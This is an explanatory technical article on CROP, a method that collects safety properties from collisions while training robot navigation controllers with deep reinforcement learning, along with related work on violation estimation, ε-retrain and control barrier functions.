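# CROP: collecting safety properties during training for robot navigation without a map (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, ICRA 2023)

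## Navigation without a map and hand-written safety properties

CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties) is a method for training robots to collide less. When the robot hits something during training, CROP creates a rule of the form "in situations like this one, do not take that action" and merges it with any similar rule. It penalises the robot according to how often its controller would break the collected rules. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced CROP in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* at ICRA 2023, the IEEE's robotics and automation conference. Engineers already used such rules, known as safety properties, but wrote them by hand before training started. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli developed CROP because the hand-written rules covered few of a robot's actual collisions.

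### One robot, nine numbers, three actions

In mapless navigation, a robot must reach a target using only local sensor readings and the target's relative position. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022), co-written by Marzari and Farinelli, studies a simple version of this task with a TurtleBot3, a small, fairly cheap robot that many robotics labs use. Seven lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser beams, are spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, each with a range of one metre. At each step, the controller receives those seven distances plus the distance and angle to the target, then chooses to move forward, turn left or turn right. It has no floor plan and cannot detect obstacles outside the beams.

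The controller is a neural network trained by trial and error using deep reinforcement learning (DRL). Its mapping from the robot's observations to actions is called the policy. After each step, the training program computes a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. In Amir and colleagues' setup, the reward per step was three times the reduction in distance to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage extra steps. The robot received 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle.

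This works very well, measured by how often the robot reaches its target. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had each reached a success rate of at least 96% in training. They then used a verification tool to search for any situation in which a policy drives forward into an obstacle although another direction is free. The tool found one for 752 of the 780 policies. One such situation doesn't make a policy dangerous in daily use, since it may almost never come up. But success rates don't distinguish these policies from the 28 for which the tool found none.

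### Penalties and constraints

To train a robot to stay safe as well as reach its destination, researchers add a second signal, called the cost. It is positive when an interaction is unsafe, which here means the robot collides, and zero otherwise. They usually use it in one of two ways.

One is a penalty, where the learning algorithm maximises the reward minus some quantity Z. In the simplest case, Z is the cost. The loss of 1 for a collision in the setup above is such a penalty.

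The other is a constraint. The reward stays as it was, and the algorithm must keep the expected total cost at or below a threshold that the designer fixes in advance:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ threshold

Algorithms commonly handle this with a Lagrangian multiplier, a penalty weight on collisions that rises while the total cost exceeds the threshold and falls once the cost is below it. Lagrangian PPO (LPPO), one of the baselines in the CROP experiments, adds such a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm that CROP also builds on.

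Marzari and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints. They argue that constraints hinder exploration, so the robot fails to learn safe behaviour in complex surroundings, and that constrained methods depend on a hard-coded threshold. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, a companion paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) add that a badly tuned threshold makes the algorithm too permissive or too restrictive. They also point out that constrained methods typically train an extra estimator to predict future cost, and that this estimator needs many collisions to learn from.

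This case for penalties over constraints is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. The size of a penalty also has to be tuned. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, reports that a penalty of 1 per collision struck a good balance and that smaller ones produced more unsafe behaviour. And the theoretical argument that penalties, unlike constraints, can leave the best policy unchanged fails for navigation, as Marchesini and colleagues concede in a footnote, because a safe policy has to go around obstacles. That leaves the practical argument that nobody knows beforehand how many collisions a constraint should allow.

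Whether the cost is used as a penalty or a constraint, a collision yields only one positive number for one state and one action. That number carries no information about positions a few centimetres away from which the same action would also end in a crash, so the robot has to crash from many of them. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) still list this first among the faults of cost-based training in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the journal article that extends both 2023 papers. A safety property addresses this problem by covering a whole neighbourhood of states at once.

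### The form of a safety property

A safety property has two parts. The pre-condition is a region of observations, given as one interval for each input of the network, so that the region is a box with as many dimensions as there are inputs. The post-condition names an action that the policy must not choose anywhere in that box. For a network that scores every action and takes the one with the highest score, the CROP paper writes:

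if x ∈ X, then yₖ < yᵢ for every i ≠ k

Here x is the observation, X the box, yₖ the score of the forbidden action and yᵢ the scores of the others.

The paper's worked example is the safety property "do not move forward while there is an obstacle in front". The robot has five lidar readings, x₀ to x₄, where small values mean a near obstacle and values close to 1 mean open space. Two more inputs, x₅ and x₆, give the distance and heading of the target.

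| Input | Interval | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ (front beam) | [0, 0.05] | an obstacle is right ahead |
| x₁, x₃ (beams next to it) | [0.03, 0.08] | the obstacle fills these beams too |
| x₀, x₄ (outer beams) | [0.95, 1] | both sides are open |
| x₅, x₆ (target) | [−1, 1] | the target may be anywhere |

The post-condition is y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂, where y₀ is the score for moving forward and y₁ and y₂ are the scores for turning. Leaving the target's position unconstrained matters because the rule must also hold when the target is straight behind the obstacle, where the reward encourages the robot to move forward.

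The 0.05 is the distance, on the sensor's normalised scale, that Marchesini and colleagues found their TurtleBot3 needs to turn away at full speed. With less room than that, moving forward at full speed means a collision. The value depends on the robot's top speed, so a faster robot would need a larger one.

Taken literally, the paper's inequality is stricter than its wording. "Do not choose forward" requires only that some other action score higher, but the formula requires forward to score lowest. If forward scores 2, left 1 and right 3, the robot turns right, which the wording allows, but y₀ < y₁ is false. The wording gives the intended meaning, because Marzari writes the condition in his thesis as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, and the algorithm in the companion paper counts a failure only when the forbidden action has the highest score.

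### Violation, and the trouble with computing it exactly

Trained policies seldom respect a property throughout its box. A standard verification tool reports only whether a bad input exists, so a policy that fails in one corner gets the same verdict as a policy that fails everywhere. In 2021 Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the verdict with a fraction, the violation rate:

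violation = (size of the part of the box where the policy breaks the property) ÷ (size of the whole box)

A value of 0 means the policy provably respects the property, and a value of 0.2 means it picks the forbidden action in a fifth of the box.

Corsi and colleagues had some evidence that violation tracks real danger. They compared six networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that serves as a standard test case. All six had the same maximum reward, so reward did not distinguish them. On two simple rules (never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and the mirror image), the networks' violation ranged from about 50% down to about 5%. Their estimated collision rates fell in the same order, from 14.21% to 0.72%, though six networks on one task is a small sample.

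Violation differs from the probability of a collision because it counts every point of the box equally, while a moving robot visits some points constantly and others never. The 2021 paper calls the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, based on a pole-balancing task in which the policy rarely entered the violating states. An earlier preprint, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020), says the rate may be an upper or a lower bound. The preprint is right, because a policy that keeps steering into a violating corner of the box will fail more often than the size of the corner suggests.

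Computing the fraction exactly requires formal verification, a mathematical check of the network's outputs over the whole box. This is difficult because each of the network's ReLU units has two modes, passing positive numbers on unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. A solver that tries every combination of modes for n units faces up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

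Computing the violation requires still more work, because it measures how much of the input is bad, not just whether any is. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, showed that this counting version is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether the box contains any violating input and whether it contains any safe input. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a toy network with two inputs, the method found 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. The number of pieces grows quickly with more inputs and larger networks, and the method can't handle even moderately large networks.

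The CROP paper moves a little too quickly from "NP-complete" to "unfeasible during training", because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers often do reasonably well in practice, and Amir and colleagues usually had answers to their single-step collision questions within seconds, on networks with two layers of 16 units. Measured running times are better evidence that exact verification is too slow. Marchesini and colleagues timed ProVe, the verifier from the 2021 paper, on three navigation properties, and computing the exact violation took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average. Because the policy changes throughout training, the violation has to be recomputed each time the robot collides. At that speed, a thousand collisions would require more than 43 hours of verification. Both 2023 papers therefore estimate violation by random sampling, which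 takes a fraction of a second.

### Collisions that no property covers

Sampling solves the problem of speed, but it still requires properties to sample from. According to Marzari and colleagues, earlier work that used violation in DRL relied on three to five broad properties, such as not turning right when close to an obstacle. To write even these, the designer has to know the robot's dimensions and velocities, whether the obstacles move, and what shape they have. Writing such properties may not be feasible for a four-legged robot with several joints in each leg.

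Even when designers know enough to write safety properties by hand, their list still misses some dangerous situations. In the five-beam example, suppose a thin post stands in front of the robot. The front beam reads 0.03, but the beams beside it pass the post and read perhaps 0.6. That is outside [0.03, 0.08], so the property does not apply and the robot may drive into the post without violating it. The companion paper's version of the rule, for a robot with eleven beams, avoids this by allowing any reading on every beam except the front one, but it does not cover obstacles that approach from behind. Marzari and colleagues had to add properties for the robot's back to their own hand-written set because some of their obstacles moved. Longer lists can have gaps too. Corsi and colleagues estimated a collision rate of 0.56% for a network that satisfied all 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu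 benchmark.

In a simulated arena with fixed obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many hand-written properties had a box containing each unsafe state the robot reached. The average stayed below one over training. Since each count is a whole number, some unsafe states must have matched no property, which left the violation penalty with no region to measure. The penalty therefore carried less information about these collisions than a plain cost would have, although it was designed to carry more.

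As a partial remedy, their program generated one additional property whenever the robot reached an unsafe state, with a fixed-size box around that state and the action just taken as the forbidden one. This guaranteed at least one property for every unsafe state, but the hand-written list stayed in place, and the paper did not settle how to collect and refine properties during training. Writing a longer list doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Marzari later tried 15 navigation properties and got more collisions than with collected ones. CROP drops the hand-written list from training and builds the whole set from the robot's own collisions.

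## How a collision becomes a safety property

The robot in the CROP experiments has 21 lidar beams spread over the full circle around it. With the target's distance and heading, that makes 23 inputs. It has six actions: it can drive forward, turn left or right on the spot, turn left or right while moving, or stand still. Suppose it drives forward and hits an obstacle. The simulator returns a positive cost, and the training program of Marzari and colleagues responds as follows:

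1. It goes back one step, to the observation just before the collision and the action that the robot took there. A rule about the moment of contact would come too late, because by then the robot has already made its mistake.
2. It draws a box around that observation. Every reading x becomes an interval [x − ε, x], where ε is a small fixed width, so the rule also covers similar states that the robot has not visited.
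3. It forbids the action everywhere in the box, which completes the new safety property.
4. It compares the new property with those it already holds for the same action and merges it with any similar one. Otherwise a robot that scrapes along a wall would fill the memory with near-copies of a single rule.
5. When a new episode starts, it empties the memory, which the paper calls the buffer. An episode is one run of at most 500 steps.

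The companion paper already drew a box around each unsafe state. The buffer and the merging are new in CROP.

Each interval extends only downwards from the reading. Marzari explains in his thesis that this excludes "potentially unfeasible configurations", such as a beam reading 1.05 when the maximum is 1. He doesn't mention a further justification, which is that a smaller lidar reading means a nearer obstacle, so obstacles in every state in the box are at least as close as in the state that led to the crash. This doesn't hold for every input. Marzari also ran CROP on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot for which going too fast counts as unsafe, so an interval below the recorded speed covers slower, safer states.

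CROP treats the target's distance and heading like any other reading, so a new property applies only when both are close to what they were before the crash. The hand-written rule in the five-beam example let the target be anywhere, which seems to help. Marchesini and colleagues trained one set of robots with boxes of the same width on every input and another with boxes that allowed any target position. The second set did better, although the first still did better than robots trained with a plain collision penalty.

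Emptying the buffer between episodes keeps it small where collisions are frequent and limits the penalty to dangers the robot has met in the current episode. But the robot then starts every episode without any properties and has to collide again before it has one. CROP can only merge properties if the robot collides more than once in an episode. This is possible in the CROP experiments because the robot can drive through the obstacles, which show up on the lidar but aren't solid. Marchesini and colleagues also built arenas in which the first collision ends the episode. CROP would never hold more than one property in those arenas, so it would have nothing to merge.

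### When two properties merge

To merge properties, the program needs a test of whether they describe the same danger. Marzari and colleagues define when they don't. Two properties P and P′ for the same action are *not* similar if at least one input i meets both of these conditions:

(Pᵢ ⊆ ψ or P′ᵢ ⊆ ψ) and |Pᵢ − P′ᵢ| > β

Here Pᵢ and P′ᵢ are the two properties' intervals for input i. The danger interval ψ contains the readings that may signal an unsafe situation, [0, 0.09] in the paper's example. The threshold β was 0.1 in the experiments. The subtraction follows interval arithmetic:

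[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The result runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a point in one interval and a point in the other. The rule compares β with the smallest absolute difference, which is the gap between the intervals, or zero if they overlap.

The paper illustrates this with two crashes that happened while the robot was driving forward. In one, the obstacle is in front and slightly to the right, and the leftmost beam has the interval [0.95, 1]. In the other, the obstacle is on the left, and the same beam has [0.04, 0.09]. Subtracting gives [0.95 − 0.09, 1 − 0.04], or [0.86, 0.96]. One of the two intervals lies inside ψ, and 0.86 is well above 0.1, so the properties stay separate. The condition on ψ prevents differences in distant surroundings from separating properties. Without it, two crashes into the same obstacle could produce separate properties because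 a far wall was closer in one than in the other.

An example with a three-beam robot illustrates the whole procedure. Let ε = 0.05, ψ = [0, 0.09] and β = 0.1, and suppose the robot crashes three times while driving forward. Its readings just before the crashes were (0.90, 0.05, 0.60) for A, (0.80, 0.07, 0.50) for B and (0.05, 0.90, 0.60) for C.

| | Left | Front | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | [0.85, 0.90] | [0, 0.05] | [0.55, 0.60] |
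| Box B | [0.75, 0.80] | [0.02, 0.07] | [0.45, 0.50] |
| Gap between A and B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A and B merged | [0.75, 0.90] | [0, 0.07] | [0.45, 0.60] |
| Box C | [0, 0.05] | [0.85, 0.90] | [0.55, 0.60] |
| Gap between merged box and C | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0 |

In A and B, only the front intervals lie inside ψ. They overlap, so the program merges the two boxes, taking the lower minimum and the higher maximum for each beam. C stays separate because its left interval lies inside ψ and is 0.70 away from the merged one. The robot now has two rules against driving forward, one for an obstacle ahead and one for an obstacle close on the left.

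The merged box has a volume of 0.15 × 0.07 × 0.15 = 0.001575, which is 6.3 times the 0.00025 that A and B covered together. Most of it therefore contains states where nobody has seen a collision, such as (0.77, 0.03, 0.58). That state is surely dangerous because an obstacle is almost touching the front of the robot, so the generalisation is sensible here. But this ratio grows quickly with the number of inputs. If two boxes of width 0.05 are offset by only 0.01 on each of 23 inputs, the merged box has about 33 times the volume that the two covered.

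A more serious problem is that β limits the difference between readings only on inputs where at least one interval lies inside ψ. On all other inputs, the readings can be any distance apart and the boxes still merge. In the paper's illustration of a merge, the rightmost beam ends up with the interval [0.25, 0.7].

The rule can even produce a property that forbids driving forward when the front beam detects no nearby obstacle. Suppose the three-beam robot crashes again at (0.85, 0.12, 0.55). The merged front interval grows to [0, 0.12], which no longer fits inside ψ. The robot then hits a thin post that stands between two beams, at (0.90, 0.90, 0.60). Neither box has any interval inside ψ, so the rule does not distinguish them and merges them into a single property. That property forbids driving forward for every front reading from 0 to 0.90, as long as the side readings match.

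It's also unclear how the rule should treat the target. The formula applies to all inputs, and a heading of 0.05 lies inside ψ even though it only means that the target is almost straight ahead. The paper leaves the target out of its examples for simplicity.

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, replaced the rule with a stricter one. Their method, ε-retrain, collects boxes in much the same way but uses them as places where the robot restarts and practises. It merges [a, b] with [c, d] only if both ends are close, on every input:

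max(|a − c|, |b − d|) ≤ β

The danger interval is gone, and boxes can no longer grow without limit. Every new box must match the stored one at both ends, so no interval can become wider than its starting width plus β. In the three-beam example, that limit is 0.15. A and B still barely merge, and the crash into the post stays separate. With β = 0.03, the value Marzari settled on for ε-retrain, A and B would stay separate too. His thesis contains both the original rule for CROP and the stricter one for ε-retrain.

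### The printed algorithm never stores anything

Anyone who programs CROP exactly as the paper prints it will not collect a single property. After the program has drawn the new box, the pseudocode continues, in plain words:

- For every stored property whose box contains the previous state and which forbids the same action:
  - if no similar property exists, add the new one to the buffer;
  - otherwise, merge the two.

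The instruction to add a property is inside the loop over the buffer. The buffer is empty when the episode starts, so the loop doesn't run at the first collision and no property is stored. The same happens at every later collision until the end of training.

Putting a few properties in the buffer beforehand wouldn't fix this. The previous state is the upper corner of the new box, so any stored box that contains that state overlaps the new one on every input, and every gap is zero. Zero is never greater than β, so the two boxes never qualify as dissimilar and the program never adds the new one. It could only enlarge boxes already in the buffer. In the three-beam example, crash B would change nothing even if box A were already stored, because (0.80, 0.07, 0.50) lies outside box A.

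The error is almost certainly in the printed version only. The paper's example of dissimilar properties has boxes 0.86 apart, which could never contain the same state, and its experiments collected many properties. Yet the text next to the pseudocode describes the same faulty selection, and section 4.2 of Marzari's 2026 thesis repeats it in both prose and pseudocode. The error may have come from the procedure for estimating violation, which first selects the properties that contain the unsafe state. That filter makes sense there because other properties don't apply to that state.

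The pseudocode for ε-retrain does work. It searches the whole buffer for a similar area. If it finds one, it merges the new area with it and stores the result; otherwise, it stores the new area as it is. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, write that CROP's safety properties are "also referred to as retrain areas", so it's reasonable to take ε-retrain's procedure as the one intended for CROP.

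CROP would need two changes to ε-retrain's merging procedure. Retrain areas have no forbidden action, but CROP's properties do, so the search has to be limited to properties that forbid the same action. The program should also delete the old box after a merge, because merging is partly meant to keep the buffer small. The ε-retrain pseudocode omits this step. The two methods also differ in how long they keep what they collect. ε-retrain keeps its areas from one episode to the next, up to 500 of them in Marzari's settings.

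### How much hand design is left

Marzari and colleagues argue that ε in CROP, unlike the distance in a hand-written property, requires no knowledge of the task. It starts at an arbitrary small value, which refinement then adjusts. This is only partly right, because merging can widen a box but never shrink it, so nothing corrects an ε that starts too large. Even if the robot takes the forbidden action inside the box without colliding, the box stays the same until the buffer is emptied.

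Later, for ε-retrain, Marzari had a basis for choosing the width. The value for navigation, 0.025, came from the precision of the simulated lidar, and the value for running robots, 0.01, came from a search over several values. The thesis calls the initial ε in CROP arbitrary, but a few pages earlier it says the area around a collision is based on information such as the robot's size and top speed.

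Setting the danger interval ψ takes even more knowledge. To choose [0, 0.09], a designer has to know which inputs are distances, how the sensor scales them, and how close is too close for this robot. Writing a property by hand takes much the same information. β also needs tuning, and Marzari and colleagues chose 0.1 as a good trade-off between the number of properties and the information they give the robot. The exact numbers may not be critical, since performance changed fairly little when Marzari varied the box width and the threshold in ε-retrain. That result doesn't transfer directly to CROP, though, because ε-retrain used the boxes as starting points for practice, under the stricter merging rule.

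Someone also has to define the cost signal. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this in the ε-retrain paper and reply that research on safe reinforcement learning commonly assumes one. That's a fair answer for collisions in a simulator, which can detect when two objects touch. A cost signal is harder to provide when the unsafe event is difficult to detect, and CROP can't create a property for an event that the signal misses.

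What CROP really removes is the need to imagine every arrangement of obstacles in which the robot might crash.

### What a collision can't teach

The drawback is that CROP collects a property only when the robot crashes, so a near miss adds none. Marzari attributes CROP's slow start in training to this, since the robot has to go through many different unsafe situations before its properties are informative. In a simulator those crashes use only computing time, but in a real building they would cause damage.

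Each property also forbids just one action. Suppose the robot is in a narrow dead end where driving forward, turning left while moving and turning right while moving all lead to a crash. CROP forbids all three actions only after the robot has crashed in each of these ways within one episode. Marchesini and colleagues named this as a limitation of the properties their program generated after collisions, and kept the hand-written ones partly for that reason. CROP dropped the hand-written properties but still has this limitation.

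When obstacles move, the robot's last action may not have caused the collision. Suppose a moving cylinder hits the robot while it stands still. The collision triggers the cost, and CROP forbids standing still in that situation. This is sometimes right, because the robot could have moved out of the way. But the robot's observation contains only distances at a single moment, not speeds, so the property also applies when a cylinder that produces the same readings is moving away.

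Sometimes the robot should stand still. Marchesini and colleagues point out that an obstacle can move onto the robot's target, and the robot then has to wait for it to leave. A robot that has learned not to stand still near a cylinder may drive off instead. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles make the task partially observable, so they extended the lidar to cover the full circle. The robot can then detect an obstacle behind it, but it still can't tell which way the obstacle is moving.

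CROP also assumes that states close to a collision are dangerous. Marzari and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for ε-retrain. Where it fails, as in their power-grid task, they set the width to zero and keep only the exact state. This would do little for CROP, because a new box of zero width would contain a single state, so the property would cover no more than the plain cost does.

Marzari's thesis adds two more limitations. First, the method works on lists of numbers such as lidar readings and is difficult to extend to cameras. A useful property would need images of related scenes, and generating those requires a model of the robot's surroundings, because shifting every pixel slightly only produces a noisy image of the same scene. Second, CROP can't guarantee safe behaviour during training. Marzari says that constrained methods can't either, and that he uses formal verification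 to check the networks after training.

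## How the collected properties guide learning

After a collision, CROP estimates how much the policy violates the stored properties that apply and subtracts that estimate from the reward. ε-retrain instead uses its boxes, which are regions of states, as starting points for training. Both methods work only during training, so in 2025 Marzari and colleagues also built a controller that corrects the robot's actions while it drives.

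### From property to penalty

Marzari sets out the calculation in his thesis:

1. The program selects every property whose box contains the dangerous observation.
2. It draws m random points from each of these boxes. In the CROP experiments, m was 10,000.
3. It runs each point through the policy network, which returns a score for every action.
4. It counts the points where the box's forbidden action has the highest score and divides by the total number of points.

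Suppose the robot has crashed twice near the same spot, once driving forward and once turning left. Two properties now contain the observation, and the program draws 10,000 points from each box. Driving forward is the highest-scoring action for 4,500 of the points in the first box, and turning left is the highest-scoring action for 1,500 of the points in the second. That makes 6,000 forbidden choices out of 20,000, so the violation is 0.3.

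PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

Here R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is the average over many runs of the policy. Z is the penalty, which is the violation for PPO_CROP (0.3 in the example) and 1 per collision for PPO_cost.

The violation carries more information than a fixed penalty because it also reflects what the policy would do nearby. For example, two policies might crash at the same spot, but one would drive forward from 95% of the surrounding box, while the other has learned to turn away from all but 5% of it. PPO_cost subtracts 1 from the reward in both cases, but PPO_CROP subtracts 0.95 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second. The penalty shrinks as the policy improves, even while the robot is still crashing. Estimating the violation requires running the network but no extra driving.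 Marzari et al. report that collecting properties and estimating violation added at most 30% to PPO's training time, about as much as the extra networks that constrained methods need.

The collected properties influence the policy only through the size of the penalty. PPO receives one number for the step the robot took, just as it does with a plain cost, and doesn't directly lower the forbidden action's score at the 10,000 sampled points. The printed CROP algorithm computes the violation only after a collision. The earlier algorithm of Marchesini and colleagues computes it whenever the current state lies inside a property's box, so it can penalise a robot that gets too close without touching anything.

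The violation is also an average and can't exceed 1, so PPO_CROP is never penalised more for a crash than PPO_cost is. Since Marzari et al. found that fixed penalties below 1 led to more unsafe behaviour, any advantage of CROP must come from how the penalty varies.

The thesis's formula for the penalty also differs from its algorithm. The formula uses the probability that the policy picks the forbidden action, but the algorithm counts only the points where that action has the highest score. During training, PPO picks actions at random according to the probabilities the network gives them. If the network gives driving forward a 40% chance and turning left 60% everywhere in the box, the formula yields a violation of 0.4 but the algorithm yields 0, so the robot could keep crashing without any penalty.

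The penalty also breaks the Markov property, a standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. CROP's penalty also depends on the current policy and on earlier collisions in the episode, so the same crash may bring a penalty of 0.8 early in training and 0.1 later. Marzari tried adding the policy's previous action probabilities and the training step to the robot's observations, but left them out because the robots learned more slowly. These inputs would have solved only part of the problem anyway, since they don't include the stored properties.

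### How accurate the estimate is

Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with exact verification on ten policies saved at random moments during training. They used three hand-written properties, each forbidding movement towards a nearby obstacle.

| Forbidden action | Exact violation | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
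| Left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
| Right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Mean time | about 2 min 37 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

With 10,000 samples, the mean differs from the exact one by 0.36 percentage points, and the calculation is about 2,600 times faster than the exact one. Using 10,000 samples instead of 100 takes hardly any longer, because the network processes the points in parallel. All nine sampled values are slightly below the exact ones. Random errors should fall on both sides, so the two programs probably count a little differently, but the gap is too small to matter for a penalty.

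In their 2025 journal article, Marzari and colleagues added a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari derives it from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of random events is likely to stray from its expected value. To estimate a property's violation to within τ, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

m ≥ (3/τ²) ln(2/δ)

points. An error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 6,360 points. With CROP's 10,000 points, the error is at most 0.033 with 95% confidence, so an estimate of 0.3 for one property means a true violation between 0.267 and 0.333.

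This bound is looser than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.014 for the same 10,000 points and 95% confidence. It also fills a gap in the thesis's derivation, which uses a Chernoff bound that applies only when the true violation is larger than τ. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't have this condition, so Marzari's formula is correct for every violation.

The guarantee helps little when the violation is very small. If the true value is 0.007%, a sample of 10,000 random points misses every bad input about half the time. Marzari acknowledges that sampling becomes inefficient in such cases and attributes this to the difficulty of the counting problem. This hardly matters for a penalty, because such a small violation would barely change the reward. But finding no violation in a sample can't certify that a finished policy is safe.

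### Practising where the robot crashed

In ordinary training, each episode starts from a random state. Any particular dangerous situation comes up rarely, so the learning algorithm has few examples for learning the best action there. ε-retrain, which Marzari and colleagues presented at AAMAS in 2025, supplies more of these examples.

Before each episode, with probability ε, the program picks one of its stored retrain areas and draws a state from it, and the simulator starts the robot in a similar situation. Otherwise, the episode starts at random as usual. ε starts at 1 and falls linearly to a minimum. The robot still loses a little reward for each collision, 0.1 in the experiments.

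Marzari and colleagues made ε decay so that the robot wouldn't keep practising on a poor selection of states. In the theoretical part of the paper ε falls to zero, but in their experiments the best minimum was 0.5, the highest of the three they tried. With that minimum, ε stops decaying three quarters of the way through training, and about half of the episodes after that start in a retrain area. The method needs a simulator that can restore a chosen situation, so it can't be used in the same way on a physical robot.

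The paper's theoretical result extends one for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that preceded PPO. TRPO predicts how an update will change the total reward, using experience from the old policy. When half or some other share ε of the episodes start in retrain areas, Marzari and colleagues prove this limit on the prediction error:

error ≤ [4α²γ / (1 − γ)²] × [k(1 − ε) + k′ε]

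α measures how much the old and new policies differ. k is the largest advantage after an ordinary start, where the advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average. k′ is the same quantity after a start in a retrain area. Every retrain start is also a possible ordinary start, so k′ can't exceed k, and the limit is never worse than TRPO's. If the predicted gain is larger than the limit, the update must increase the expected total reward. This is what the paper means by guaranteed monotonic improvement.

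The guarantee concerns reward, so it doesn't ensure fewer collisions. It also applies only to the average over both kinds of start. If ε = 0.5 and an update adds 2 to the reward after retrain starts but subtracts 1 after ordinary starts, the average rises by 0.5 even though the robot has become worse at its normal task.

The limit is also useful only for very small updates. With γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so α² has to be tiny. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the underlying theory doesn't hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later overview, Marzari and colleagues still take the result as a sign that returning to unsafe regions consistently makes policies safer. That doesn't follow from the theorem, so the evidence for ε-retrain has to come from experiments.

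The experiments used 50 training runs per method. For the navigation task, Marzari and colleagues chose three retrain areas and used formal verification to measure how much of each area would lead to a collision. The table gives the average violation in percent, first without ε-retrain and then with it.

| Algorithm | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012 → 0.007 | 0.017 → 0.011 | 0.59 → 0.22 |
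| TRPO | 0.015 → 0.014 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.8 → 1 |
| LPPO | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.05 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.012 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005 → 0.0004 | 0.012 → 0.007 | 0.58 → 0.46 |

Violation fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. It fell substantially for PPO and LPPO but hardly changed for TRPO. The test favours ε-retrain because the three areas came from its own training runs, and its policies had trained in similar areas.

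The gains during navigation training were smaller. The constrained algorithms had to limit collisions to 20 steps per 500-step episode. With ε-retrain, the share of training during which LPPO broke this limit fell from 46% to 44%, and Lagrangian TRPO's share fell from 64% to 56%. The effect was much larger for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, where LPPO's figure fell from 57% to 4%. In a power-grid task, however, LPPO's figure rose from 44% to 59%.

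Marzari and colleagues also tried TRPO policies on a real TurtleBot3, in difficult situations where obstacles blocked some or all of the lidar's view. The ordinary policy tended to drive straight for the target and collide, while the policy trained with ε-retrain took a longer, safer route. They give no collision counts for these runs, so the size of the difference on the real robot is unknown.

An extended version of ε-retrain appeared in a journal in 2026. Marzari describes the extension in his thesis. It covers algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn a value for each action. It replaces the restarts with extra sampling from the retrain areas, and he proves that Q-learning still converges to the correct values with this sampling.

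### Correcting actions after training

The penalty and the extra practice make collisions less likely, but neither guarantees that the trained network won't drive into a wall. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) write in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* that penalties and constraints provide safety only in expectation, which isn't enough for deployment. They therefore add a layer between the policy and the motors.

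This layer finds unsafe regions differently from CROP. During training, the program only records the states and actions that led to collisions. After training, a person writes a safety property for the neighbourhood of each recorded collision. A verification tool then searches these neighbourhoods offline and lists the parts where the finished policy is likely to act unsafely. This requires much of the manual work that CROP was meant to remove.

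The layer corrects actions with a control barrier function, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety:

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d_safe²

p is the robot's position, p_obs the position of a detected obstacle, and d_safe the distance the robot must keep. The layer requires that h change no faster than its current value allows:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. The robot may approach an obstacle, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

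If the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, d_safe is 0.3 metres and α is 1, then h = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Driving straight at the obstacle at v metres per second reduces h by 2 × 0.5 × v = v per second, so the robot may go no faster than 0.16 metres per second. If the policy outputs 0.2, the layer subtracts 0.04. At 0.3 metres, h is zero and the robot may not get any closer. The layer makes the smallest change in speed and turning rate that satisfies the condition, and leaves safe actions unchanged.

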